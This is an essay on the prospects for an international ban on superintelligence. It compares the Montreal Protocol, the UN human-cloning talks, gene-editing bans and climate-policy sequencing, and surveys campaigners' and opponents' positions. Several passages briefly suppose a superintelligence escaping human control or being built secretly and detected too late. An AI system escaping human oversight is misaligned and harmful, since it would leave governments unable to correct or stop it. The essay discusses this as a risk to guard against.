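Barrett argues that with a threat like this, each state that joins can give the next one a reason to join. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on one of his later papers, gives a simple version of the model. The numbers here are invented.

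In an example with ten identical states, giving up CFCs costs a state $7 million, and each state that does so brings every state, itself included, $2 million in benefits. If all ten give them up, each gains $13 million (10 × 2 − 7). But a state that acts alone recovers only $2 million of its $7 million, a net loss of $5 million, so no state gives them up.

Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading with each other, and that each lost trading partner costs a state $2 million. A state that joins pays the $5 million and loses its trade with non-members, while a state that stays out loses its trade with members. A state benefits from the other states' cuts whether or not it joins, so those benefits don't affect its choice.

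| Other states already in | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 + 9 × 2 = 23 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | 5 + 6 × 2 = 17 | 6 | Stay out |
| 5 | 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 | 10 | Stay out |
| 6 | 5 + 3 × 2 = 11 | 12 | Join |
| 9 | 5 | 18 | Join |

Joining pays once six other states are members. More generally, if *N* is the number of states, *z* the number of other members, *c* the net cost of joining and *g* the loss per trading partner, joining pays when

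g × (2z − (N − 1)) > c

With seven members, no member wants to leave and every outsider wants to join, so the group grows to ten. The threat to restrict trade then works without anyone carrying it out. With fewer than seven, members do better by leaving, and the treaty collapses. Negotiators can prevent this by having the treaty take effect only after the seventh ratification, so that no country bears the cost of complying before then.

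The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals in 1986. It took effect on 1 January 1989. No small country could block it alone, unlike the nuclear test ban treaty, which all 44 states on a list must ratify.

The threat works only if trade is valuable enough. If losing each trading partner cost only $0.5 million, a state facing nine members would lose $4.5 million by staying out and $5 million by joining, so it would stay out. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) also reports experiments in which people played games of this kind. When any one player could impose the link between trade and cooperation, groups tried it more often but coordinated less reliably. Groups did better overall when the link took effect only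 after enough players had voted for it.

According to Barrett and Dannenberg, a statistical study of ratification dates by Wagner (2016) shows that the ozone treaty's trade restriction made countries more likely to join once others had. China and India joined only after the fund was created, so money probably mattered too. Barrett acknowledges that conditions were "unusually favourable", because cutting CFCs cost little compared with the deaths from skin cancer it would prevent.

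### What happened to the chemicals

The world used more than a million tonnes of CFCs a year around 1987, according to *Du Pont*, a critical study of the company. Dugoua calculates that production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade. Rich countries finished phasing out CFCs by 1996, and the rest of the world followed in 2010. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that it would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

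In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that someone was apparently making CFC-11 again. The gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. A year later scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China. Investigators had already found Chinese foam manufacturers that admitted using CFC-11. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

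The monitoring worked without China's reports or permission to inspect its factories, but it took about five years to reveal the breach. A secret training run releases nothing comparable into the air, and if it produced a superintelligence, discovering it five years later would be far too late.

### What carries over to AI

DuPont could give up CFCs and keep its customers, because they wanted refrigeration and did not care which gas provided it. Advanced AI has no agreed substitute. Specialised systems for medicine or engineering could supply some of the benefits people hope for, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow them. But the companies trying to build superintelligence want one system that can do nearly all intellectual work, and a collection of narrow tools would not replace it.

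AI developers' incentives are also nearly the reverse of the CFC producers'. DuPont was giving up an ageing, low-margin product for one it expected to sell at a much higher price, whereas leading AI developers expect their largest gains from the systems a ban would forbid. The closest parallel to the CFC industry's 1986 announcement is the proposal by OpenAI's leaders for rising limits, which stops short of a ban.

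The dispute over the harm is a less decisive difference between ozone and AI. Benedick stresses that governments acted in 1987 against "speculative future dangers" based on theories. The public was not especially alarmed either. Pielke cites an American poll from that winter that ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems. However, almost immediately after the signing, aircraft measurements linked chlorine to the ozone hole, which helped persuade governments to move from a 50% cut to a full phase-out. Supporters of an AI ban may get no such evidence before a superintelligence exists.

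A trade threat would also work better on some countries than on others. Control of advanced chips could make staying out very expensive for most countries, but the United States and China stand to give up more than the others by joining. Suppose joining would cost one of the ten states in the example a net $20 million instead of $5 million. That state would not join even if all nine others were members, because it would lose only $18 million by staying out.

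The fear of unequal regulation may carry over better to AI. A few large companies train the most advanced models, just as a few made most CFCs. If American developers expected strict limits at home, they would also have a reason to want limits on their foreign competitors. They now have less to fear than DuPont did, because no federal law limits what they may train.

Adjustments would be useful in an AI treaty because, as algorithms improved, its members could lower a compute cap without waiting for new ratifications. Each advance in refrigerants made the ozone treaty easier to obey and stricter limits easier to accept. By contrast, better training methods would make an AI cap easier to evade, and success in safety research would strengthen the case for lifting it.

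## Human cloning: many national bans and no treaty

In 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, and dozens of countries then banned human cloning. No country is known to have passed a law allowing it. Governments at the United Nations still failed to agree on a treaty, and in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration that 34 of them voted against. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human.

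### From a sheep to national bans

To make Dolly, the Scottish team took an egg from one sheep and removed its nucleus, which holds nearly all the DNA. They fused the egg with a cell from another sheep, gave it a jolt of electricity to start it dividing, and placed the embryo in a womb. The Stanford law professor Greely (2020) writes in *Human reproductive cloning* that the technique failed about 250 times before it worked.

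The same procedure has two uses. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the cloned embryo in a woman's womb. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in a dish for five or six days and take stem cells from it, which destroys it. They hoped to use these cells to grow tissue that a patient's immune system would accept. Almost all governments opposed reproductive cloning, but they disagreed about research cloning, mainly because it means creating human embryos that will be destroyed.

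Britain banned only reproductive cloning. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the country's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo by fertilisation. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Scientists could still clone embryos for research with a licence, according to Pattinson and Caulfield's survey of national laws, *Variations and voids* (2004).

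The United States has no federal ban of either kind. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted to outlaw human cloning for any purpose, as Sonfield reports in *Not Waiting for Congress to Act*. Senators who wanted to protect medical research backed narrower bills, and neither side could win enough votes. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* notes that none of the bills became law. Some states passed their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration also claimed authority over cloning experiments and stopped the work at a West Virginia laboratory run by the Raëlians, a religious group.

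Australia's parliament banned all human cloning in 2002, then narrowed the ban in 2006 to allow licensed research on cloned embryos up to 14 days old, according to The New Atlantis' *Overview of International Human Embryonic Stem Cell Laws*. It kept the ban on reproductive cloning.

Counts of national bans vary. *Dim chance for global cloning ban* (Center for Public Integrity, June 2004) reported that fewer than 30 of the UN's 191 members had outlawed reproductive cloning. *Human Cloning Policies* (Center for Genetics and Society, undated) gives a figure of about 46, and *Is Human Reproductive Cloning Inevitable* (Tobin, Kuppuswamy and colleagues, 2007) put it at more than 50. Some of the apparent growth may come from different ways of counting. By any of these counts, most countries had no ban.

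The only binding international ban is a 1998 protocol to the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention. It forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead, and took effect in 2001 after five ratifications. Its drafters avoided the dispute over research by letting each country decide what "human being" meant. The Netherlands declared that the term meant only someone who had been born. Countries must sign the convention before joining the protocol, and neither Britain nor Germany has signed. Britain found the convention too strict on embryo research, while many Germans found it too permissive.

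### The failure at the United Nations

A worldwide treaty seemed achievable. UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, had condemned reproductive cloning in a 1997 declaration, which the General Assembly endorsed unanimously. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning. They left out research cloning because they knew a broader ban could not win the near-consensus they needed, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003).

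They also wanted to act quickly, because two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, had said that they would produce the first human clone within two years. Christian Müch, a German legal adviser, said that research cloning worried him too, but that his government wanted "to win the race against irresponsible scientists". He was speaking to C-Fam, a group that campaigned for a total ban and published the remark in *UN Begins Considering "Clone and Kill" Convention*.

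Costa Rica and the United States led about 40 countries that wanted to ban both reproductive and research cloning. The Costa Rican diplomat José Joaquín Chaverri told MercatorNet that France and Germany were trying to legitimise research cloning by banning only reproductive cloning. The American government argued that once laboratories held large numbers of cloned embryos, it would be very hard to stop a clinic from quietly implanting one. Drafters of AI bans restrict precursors to advanced AI for much the same reason.

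The German government disagreed with its parliament. Stafford reported in *German cloning clash* that the Bundestag had voted overwhelmingly for an international ban on all human cloning, but that the Foreign Ministry had not signed the statement Costa Rica was circulating.

In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to suspend the talks for two years. The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the two sides still disagreed when the talks resumed, and they agreed to write a declaration instead of a treaty.

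The declaration calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life. A government can read this as a ban on all human cloning, or only on the forms it thinks conflict with those principles. South Africa's delegate said the drafters had made the text ambiguous on purpose.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). Another 36 members were absent, so fewer than half of all members voted for it. France and Germany had started the process together, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it, as did Britain, China, India and Japan. Norway banned both reproductive and research cloning at home but voted against the declaration because the text lacked consensus, so the votes against it are not a count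 of governments that wanted research cloning. Singapore's delegate said that everyone still agreed on banning reproductive cloning, but that others had "hijacked" the initiative.

### Why agreement on the core was not enough

The talks failed because each side preferred having no treaty to having the other side's treaty. Their conduct suggests this order of preference:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
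|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica and its allies | Ban all human cloning | No treaty | Ban reproductive cloning only |
| Britain and its allies | Ban reproductive cloning only | No treaty | Ban all human cloning |

If Costa Rica's allies had made a narrow treaty their second choice, as Müch apparently did, governments could probably have agreed on one. The allies objected on principle, because a narrow treaty would have let laboratories clone human embryos as long as nobody implanted them. To these governments, that meant letting people create lives on condition that someone ended them.

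As a tactic, though, holding out for the broad ban achieved little. Its supporters did not get a total ban, and countries without a cloning law were under no new obligation to ban reproductive cloning. Britain's delegate said immediately after the vote that the declaration would not affect his country's support for stem cell research.

A treaty against superintelligence could fail in the same way. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence disagree about almost everything else, and some would probably withdraw their support if the treaty also banned large training runs or research into algorithms. But a narrow AI treaty would be less useful than a narrow cloning treaty would have been. Cloning has a definite last step, placing an embryo in a womb, which a doctor does knowingly and prosecutors can prove in court. AI development has no such step, so drafters have to ban some precursors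 too, even though each addition may lose them support.

### Why nobody has cloned a person

Law explains part of the restraint. It shut the Raëlians' laboratory in West Virginia, and the threat of prison must deter many fertility doctors. But the Raëlians moved their cloning company, Clonaid, to the Bahamas, and Greely points out that many countries have never banned reproductive cloning. A determined group could still look for a country without a ban. In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 clones. It never allowed independent tests of the children, and few people believe its claims.

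Until 2013, technical difficulty was enough to explain why nobody had succeeded at human cloning. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported cloning human embryos in 2004, but the work was fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs in cloning attempts before it cloned human embryos in 2013 and obtained stem cells from them. In 2018 a Chinese team reported the first cloned monkeys. About 80 embryos made from a foetus's cells led to six pregnancies and two live births, and both monkeys survived. The clones the team made from an adult's cells died soon after birth.

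If human cloning worked equally well, each live birth would take about 40 cloned embryos and three pregnancies. A rich and reckless client might still pay for this, so since 2018 the difficulty alone explains less of why no one is known to have cloned a human.

Professional norms probably matter more than they used to, because the people with the necessary skill are now mostly reputable scientists. Mitalipov did not try to start a pregnancy. Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reports that 63 national science academies jointly urged the UN to ban reproductive cloning but allow research cloning. Most scientists could easily take this position because they wanted stem cells and had no interest in cloning babies.

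Demand was also weak. A clone would be a much younger identical twin, not a copy of a person's mind, and most infertile couples have better options. After 2006, scientists learned to turn ordinary skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, which removed much of the medical reason to clone embryos. Greely calls the lack of attempts a mystery, because grieving parents and billionaires with big egos still exist. But weak demand seems the best single explanation for recent years, and it means that laws and norms have had to restrain only a few people. This explanation also applies in countries with no ban, and it explains why public announcements stopped as well as why there have been no births.

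Tobin and colleagues argue that the national bans may have produced a rule of customary international law. They cite the many bans and the absence of any law permitting reproductive cloning. Customary law binds states without a treaty when they follow a practice consistently and believe that the law requires it. No court has tested the argument, and critics could reply that most countries had not legislated at all, which is weak evidence that they believed international law prohibited reproductive cloning.

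### Gene-edited children

Despite similar bans, children have been born from gene-edited embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a third child with edited genes was born some months later. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to make the children resistant to HIV. There is no proof that this worked. Scientists call this kind of editing heritable genome editing because any changes in the girls' eggs could pass to their children.

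In 2018 China had guidelines against such experiments but no law specifically making them a crime. A court in Shenzhen therefore convicted He of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. In 2021, after the children were born, China made implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

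A survey of 106 countries, summarised in Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021), found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. There is no worldwide treaty. Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022) reports that the Oviedo Convention bans heritable editing in the 29 countries that have ratified it.

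Japan became the latest country to legislate in July 2026, when its parliament banned the implantation of edited embryos. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Basic research stays legal, but scientists must submit their plans and wait 60 days, during which the government can order changes. Britain had similarly banned the last step in cloning while supervising the research before it.

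The American restriction is less secure because it lapses unless Congress renews it every year. Since 2015, Congress has attached a condition to the FDA's annual funding that bars the agency from considering trials of heritably modified embryos, and no trial can lawfully start without the agency's consent. Darnovsky (2019), in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, warned that some members wanted to remove the condition. A House subcommittee had dropped it from that year's bill, but the full Appropriations Committee restored it days after Darnovsky's column appeared.

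Companies have begun to challenge these limits. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about plans for a company, Manhattan Project, to edit human embryos and end genetic disease. She closed it within months and started another, Origin Genomics, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another*. Origin Genomics wants to show that the benefits of embryo editing outweigh the risks, as Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*. Some scientists privately agree but are afraid to say so because of what happened to He Jiankui, according to a column republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

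Three gene- and cell-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing in May 2025. They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), citing commercial efforts to make the practice seem normal. South Africa's national ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its guidelines in 2025, after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A public meeting in October 2026 reached no decision on whether to allow such editing, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

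Technical problems still help sustain the bans on embryo editing, because scientists cannot check every cell of an embryo for errors without destroying it. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious single-gene disorder can also already avoid doing so by having their embryos tested during IVF. If editing became safe, though, its supporters could point to sick children it might have helped, a more convincing argument than advocates of cloning ever had.

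### Weaker restraints on AI

Commercial demand for more capable AI is far stronger than demand for clones or edited babies. Developers already sell AI to businesses and governments, and they expect better systems to earn more. A ban on superintelligence would therefore have to stop large companies with lawyers and lobbyists, whereas cloning bans had to stop a religious sect and a few doctors.

Professional norms against building advanced AI are also weaker than those against cloning babies. Biologists could condemn cloning babies and continue their own work on stem cells, while many researchers at the leading AI companies would have to give up what they are trying to build. Some have signed the Statement on Superintelligence anyway, but their profession has no settled rule that would make an offender an outcast, as He Jiankui became.

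Technical difficulty may also protect people from advanced AI for less time than it has protected them from human cloning. Each cloning attempt needs human eggs and women willing to risk a failed pregnancy, and software can't supply either. AI systems, however, already do some of the research that leads to better AI. Developers do depend on advanced chips, which governments can trace and withhold more easily than fertility clinic equipment, so chip controls could partly make up for this.

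The consequences of a single breach also differ. He Jiankui's experiment put three children at risk, and China had time to punish him and write a better law. If a superintelligence escaped human control, governments might not get the chance to do the same.

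## Whether smaller laws help or hinder a larger ban

People who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence disagree about whether to work toward it through smaller laws. Some want one country to prohibit superintelligence first and use that law as the basis for a treaty. Others fear that partial measures would use up time and political support that a full ban needs. Research on climate policy gives some support to both views.

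### What the campaigners recommend

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes passing laws in individual countries first, "then building enough consensus and pressure for an international treaty". Each country would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit precursors such as automated AI research, and license advanced AI. Companies would also have to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, recommends the same order in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. Britain would prohibit superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states.

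ControlAI does not support every national restriction. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose an American ban on new data centres, like the one Sanders proposed in March. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because nobody could control such a system and it would threaten the country's own government. They argue that computing power and today's AI systems are different because armies, scientists and businesses already rely on them. They want limits on these to start only once "a critical mass of actors" has joined an agreement, as with a trigger clause.

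Leahy and Alfour's position partly conflicts with ControlAI's British draft, which would outlaw automated AI research without waiting for other countries. They are discussing computing power and existing systems, and the British draft caps neither. But British researchers would still have to give up useful work before their foreign rivals did.

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, advises in a footnote against smaller measures that would let AI research continue while keeping open the option of stopping it later. The drafters think the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late. They add that MIRI's technical governance team is working on such measures anyway, in case governments prefer them.

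The disagreement with ControlAI is therefore narrower than it looks. ControlAI would start with a prohibition in one country rather than pass a reporting rule and wait. Its leaders also distrust half-measures. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour predict that governments will favour such measures because a real ban means giving up economic and military advantages. They think only widespread understanding of extinction risk can overcome that pressure, and that a vague dislike of AI can do harm.

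The campaign group PauseAI supports both national and international pauses. PauseAI (2024) argued that individual countries "can and should" immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and that California could do so by itself. It did not expect any of them to maintain a pause for long while rivals continued. In its *Theory of Change*, however, PauseAI expects no single country to pause at all. It hopes that a small group of countries will start a treaty, or that governments with influence over Nvidia, TSMC or ASML will stop the supply of chips. Elmore's *Pause World* suggests that a treaty between the United States and China alone could be a strong base for a wider pause.

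Some people who share these fears want a slowdown instead of a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and several co-authors. They call for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries approach superintelligence slowly and publish everything except their model weights.

### Opponents of a ban

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* rejects both a pause and a treaty. It argues that Washington cannot offer the guarantees that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty work, and that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools while other countries are using AI to attack. That is a good reason not to give up existing systems unilaterally, and Leahy and Alfour largely agree, but it is a weaker objection to banning a system that nobody has built and that its makers might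 not be able to control.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects to the condition for lifting a ban. According to Marketing AI Institute, he asks how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. He expects that governments would have to create an official institution to build it, which would give control of the most powerful technology ever made to a group of states with armies and police. He calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

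Ball's prediction is accurate for at least one proposal, since Scher and colleagues envisage a single project under worldwide supervision. Supporters of a ban could reply that research on weaker systems might supply much of the evidence, or that the ban should stay in place if it doesn't. The second reply avoids the problem Ball raises but abandons the promise in the Statement on Superintelligence that the prohibition could end.

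The American bill also raises a fairness problem. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason, so someone could go to prison without meaning to build anything forbidden.

### How early climate laws led to stricter ones

The best-developed research on sequences of laws concerns climate policy. Economists generally prefer a tax or other price on carbon emissions, but governments have found high prices hard to introduce. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues asked whether weaker policies could remove the obstacles in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), a version of which appeared in *Nature Climate Change* in 2018. They identified four kinds of obstacle and looked for examples in Germany and California.

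Germany and California had both set a target of 20% renewable electricity by 2020. In the late 2000s, Germany raised its target to 30% and California to 33%. Germany later aimed for at least 80% by 2050, and California for 50% by 2030. Early subsidies and targets helped create a market for solar panels and wind turbines, and prices fell as manufacturers gained experience. Across the United States, the typical price of a large solar installation fell by almost 60% between 2007–09 and 2015. The new industry also lobbied for stricter laws and helped defend California's climate programme against a ballot initiative in 2010.

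| Obstacle | How early climate policy reduced it | What an early AI law could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Subsidies made clean technology cheaper | Very little, because giving up AI costs more as it improves |
| Opposition from those who lose | Renewable energy companies became a rival lobby | Create work for outside testers and auditors, a much smaller industry |
| Weak institutions | California's air regulator gained decades of experience before it ran a carbon market | Give a regulator staff, definitions and a list of developers |
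| Competition from places without the rule | Exposed industries received free emission permits | Delay the strictest rules until other countries adopt them |

Early policies can also cause trouble. Germany guaranteed high prices to solar producers without limiting how many could claim them. The surcharge on electricity bills that paid for this rose 47%, from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013, and the public protested. The government reformed the scheme, and by 2016 it had wholly or partly exempted from the surcharge more than 2,100 companies that used about a quarter of the country's electricity. Pahle and colleagues warn of a "bad" lock-in, in which a flawed first policy creates interests that block a better one.

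A stricter law that follows a milder one does not prove that the milder law helped. Pahle and colleagues say researchers must show that an obstacle existed, how the first policy reduced it, and that the stricter policy followed as a result, which they concede is very hard to do. They also chose two of the world's most advanced places for climate policy, so their examples can't show how often an early law led nowhere. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, Pahle says success is "by no means an automatism" and depends on planning the stages together.

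In *Starting low, reaching high?*, Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle found similar effects within individual European laws on emissions trading and renewable energy. They think it helped when lawmakers could control costs, compensate reluctant groups, move decisions to the European level and learn from experience. An AI law could copy most of these measures, except for controlling costs.

So far, AI laws have not become stricter in the same way. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators turned to transparency and dropped provisions such as liability for developers. Another Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis found that no other state had copied Colorado's broad AI law. Colorado has since weakened that law, and New York has weakened its own. The prohibitions that the EU added in 2026 do not restrict training. However, it is too early to conclude that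 AI laws cannot tighten, because they are only a few years old, while California's air regulator dates from the 1960s.

Separate national laws may make a common rule harder to write. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds broad agreement on how to regulate frontier AI, but disagreement over definitions and scope, which have often held up legislation.

### Starting with the most committed countries

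In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued for starting a treaty with a few enthusiastic countries rather than with everyone. They found that a group that begins with the most committed states and admits others later can end up with stricter rules than one that includes everyone from the beginning.

An invented example shows one way this can happen. Seven countries want to cut a pollutant by 90%, 80%, 70%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% respectively. Once all seven are members, any change needs five votes, and they vote on one percentage point at a time.

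If all seven countries start together from zero, they raise the cut to 30% and stop, because only four of them want to go further. Under the same voting rule, the three keenest countries could instead start alone and agree on 80%, with the other four joining later because they want to trade with the group. Five of the seven would then prefer a smaller cut, so they would lower it to 70% and stop, because only four want less than that.

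The example depends on late joiners having a reason to accept a rule they dislike. The ozone treaty gave them trade and money. A small AI coalition could offer access to chips if its members included the countries that control them. Without that incentive, the least willing countries would stay out, and they might include those most able to build superintelligence.

### When a mild measure displaces a strict one

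Three American researchers tested the opposite worry in six experiments, published in 2019. They asked people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and about a "green nudge", a rule that signs households up for renewable electricity unless they opt out. The nudge costs people almost nothing but would reduce emissions much less than the tax.

In the first experiment, half of the 201 participants could only accept or reject the tax, and 70% accepted it. The other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% chose the tax. The later experiments changed the wording, the nudge or the order of the questions.

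| Experiment | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with new participants | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat that stressed the tax's costs | 46% | 38% |
| Costly tax, green nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Costly tax, pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The results in the second and third rows are not statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the overall pattern is clear. A nudge toward saving for a pension had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect also appeared among the policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs influencing public policy.

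In the last experiment, support for the tax fell from 70% to 60% when people considered the nudge first. Support was 72% when the researchers also explained how little the nudge would achieve, and 73% when they instead explained that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Neither explanation reduced support for the nudge.

This suggests an answer to the objection that a weak AI law gives false assurance. The legislature can state plainly what the law leaves undone, as California's did to some extent when it found that more legislation might be necessary. The order of demands may matter too. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, so campaigners might lose little by asking for a ban and accepting a reporting law as a first step. However, a governor who signs the reporting law has an incentive to present it as a solution.

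It is uncertain whether the result applies to AI. Participants spent only a few minutes giving opinions on hypothetical policies, and the tax would have raised their own bills. A ban on superintelligence would hurt developers and investors first, so ordinary voters have less reason to look for a painless substitute. Ministers who hope for economic growth have more reason to look for one, but the experiments did not test people in their position.

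The experiments and the climate histories are compatible because they cover different periods. A mild law can lower demand for a strict one within minutes, while the industries and regulators it creates may take decades to make a strict law possible. If superintelligence is close, the initial drop in demand matters more than any help those industries and regulators might provide later.

### Development that moves elsewhere

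Opponents often argue that restraint in one country only moves development to another. Jonathan Reynolds raised a version of this against the British bill, and Leahy and Alfour make the same point about data centres. American companies could build them in the United Arab Emirates, for example, or stay in the United States and improve their algorithms. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equal to GPT-2, an early language model, has fallen from about $43,000 to $73.

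For most harms, a national law still does some good even if some of the harmful activity moves abroad. If a law stops 100 tonnes of pollution and 60 tonnes reappear elsewhere, total pollution falls by 40 tonnes. With superintelligence, one developer anywhere may be enough to cause disaster, so a national ban mainly achieves a delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone would cause a delay of about six months. A British ban would probably cause a shorter one, because most leading developers work outside Britain.

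Supporters have two replies. One is to make costly restrictions conditional on what other countries do, as Leahy and Alfour recommend. The other is that no government would want advanced AI development once it understood the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, concedes that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might take the gamble. But it argues that the evidence shows building superintelligence would be suicide, and that countries which understood this could use force against any that did not.

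That reply depends on agreement about the danger, and President Trump, for one, sees AI development as a race to win. A national ban could still show other governments that one country's lawmakers take the risk seriously enough to give something up. This benefit is modest, and would be larger if the country had a leading AI company to lose.

### Organised opposition

An early law also gives its opponents warning. Pahle and colleagues describe a standard problem in environmental politics, in which a few companies bear the costs of a rule and can organise easily, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. Frontier AI fits this pattern unusually well because so few companies build the largest models.

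Those companies and their investors have a lot of money to spend on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

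Miotti and colleagues think ControlAI would need $50 million a year for about a 10% chance of winning an international ban, and about $500 million for a 30% chance. These are guesses from an appeal for funds, and they rest on the view that a ban would not become an ordinary political contest, since almost nobody wants to die. But such a contest is likely, because many people who oppose a ban either don't believe that superintelligence would kill them or expect someone worse to build it first.

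ControlAI has shown that lawmakers will listen. It reports that its pilot campaign won the support of more than one in three of the British lawmakers it briefed, and that a single employee in Canada briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. The British lawmakers endorsed only regulation, though, which is much less politically risky than voting for a ban.

Resistance to a law can fade after it passes. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode who worked on California's SB 53, for documents about the bill. Once the bill became law, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat the company as compliant because it had signed a European code of conduct. Complying with a disclosure rule like SB 53 is cheap for a company of that size. A limit on training would threaten OpenAI's main business, so there is less reason to expect the company to adapt.

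The federal attempt to block state laws also backfired at first. Gundani (2025) lists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association among the supporters of the 2025 moratorium, which the Senate rejected almost unanimously. Business groups can therefore lose badly when they ask for no state rules at all, but the same senators might not support strict ones.

Waiting would not avoid this opposition. The industry fought SB 1047 before any such law existed, and developers will have more money and customers next year than they have now. A weak law may still not be worth passing if it provokes a large campaign against it and produces only reports.

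### How much time is left

The forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) would leave little time for step-by-step legislation. All its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance that runaway progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

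Earlier bans give a rough idea of how long the step-by-step route takes. The landmine treaty took effect four years after Belgium's national ban, and the Montreal Protocol thirteen and a half years after Oregon's ban on CFC spray cans. If a country banned superintelligence in January 2027, the same intervals would give these results:

| Pace | Treaty in force | If the AI Futures Project is right | If Erdil's median is right |
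|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Early 2031 | Probably years too late | About nine years to spare |
| Ozone | Mid-2040 | Much too late | Around the deadline |

The landmine timetable is generous, since that treaty went ahead without the United States, China and Russia.

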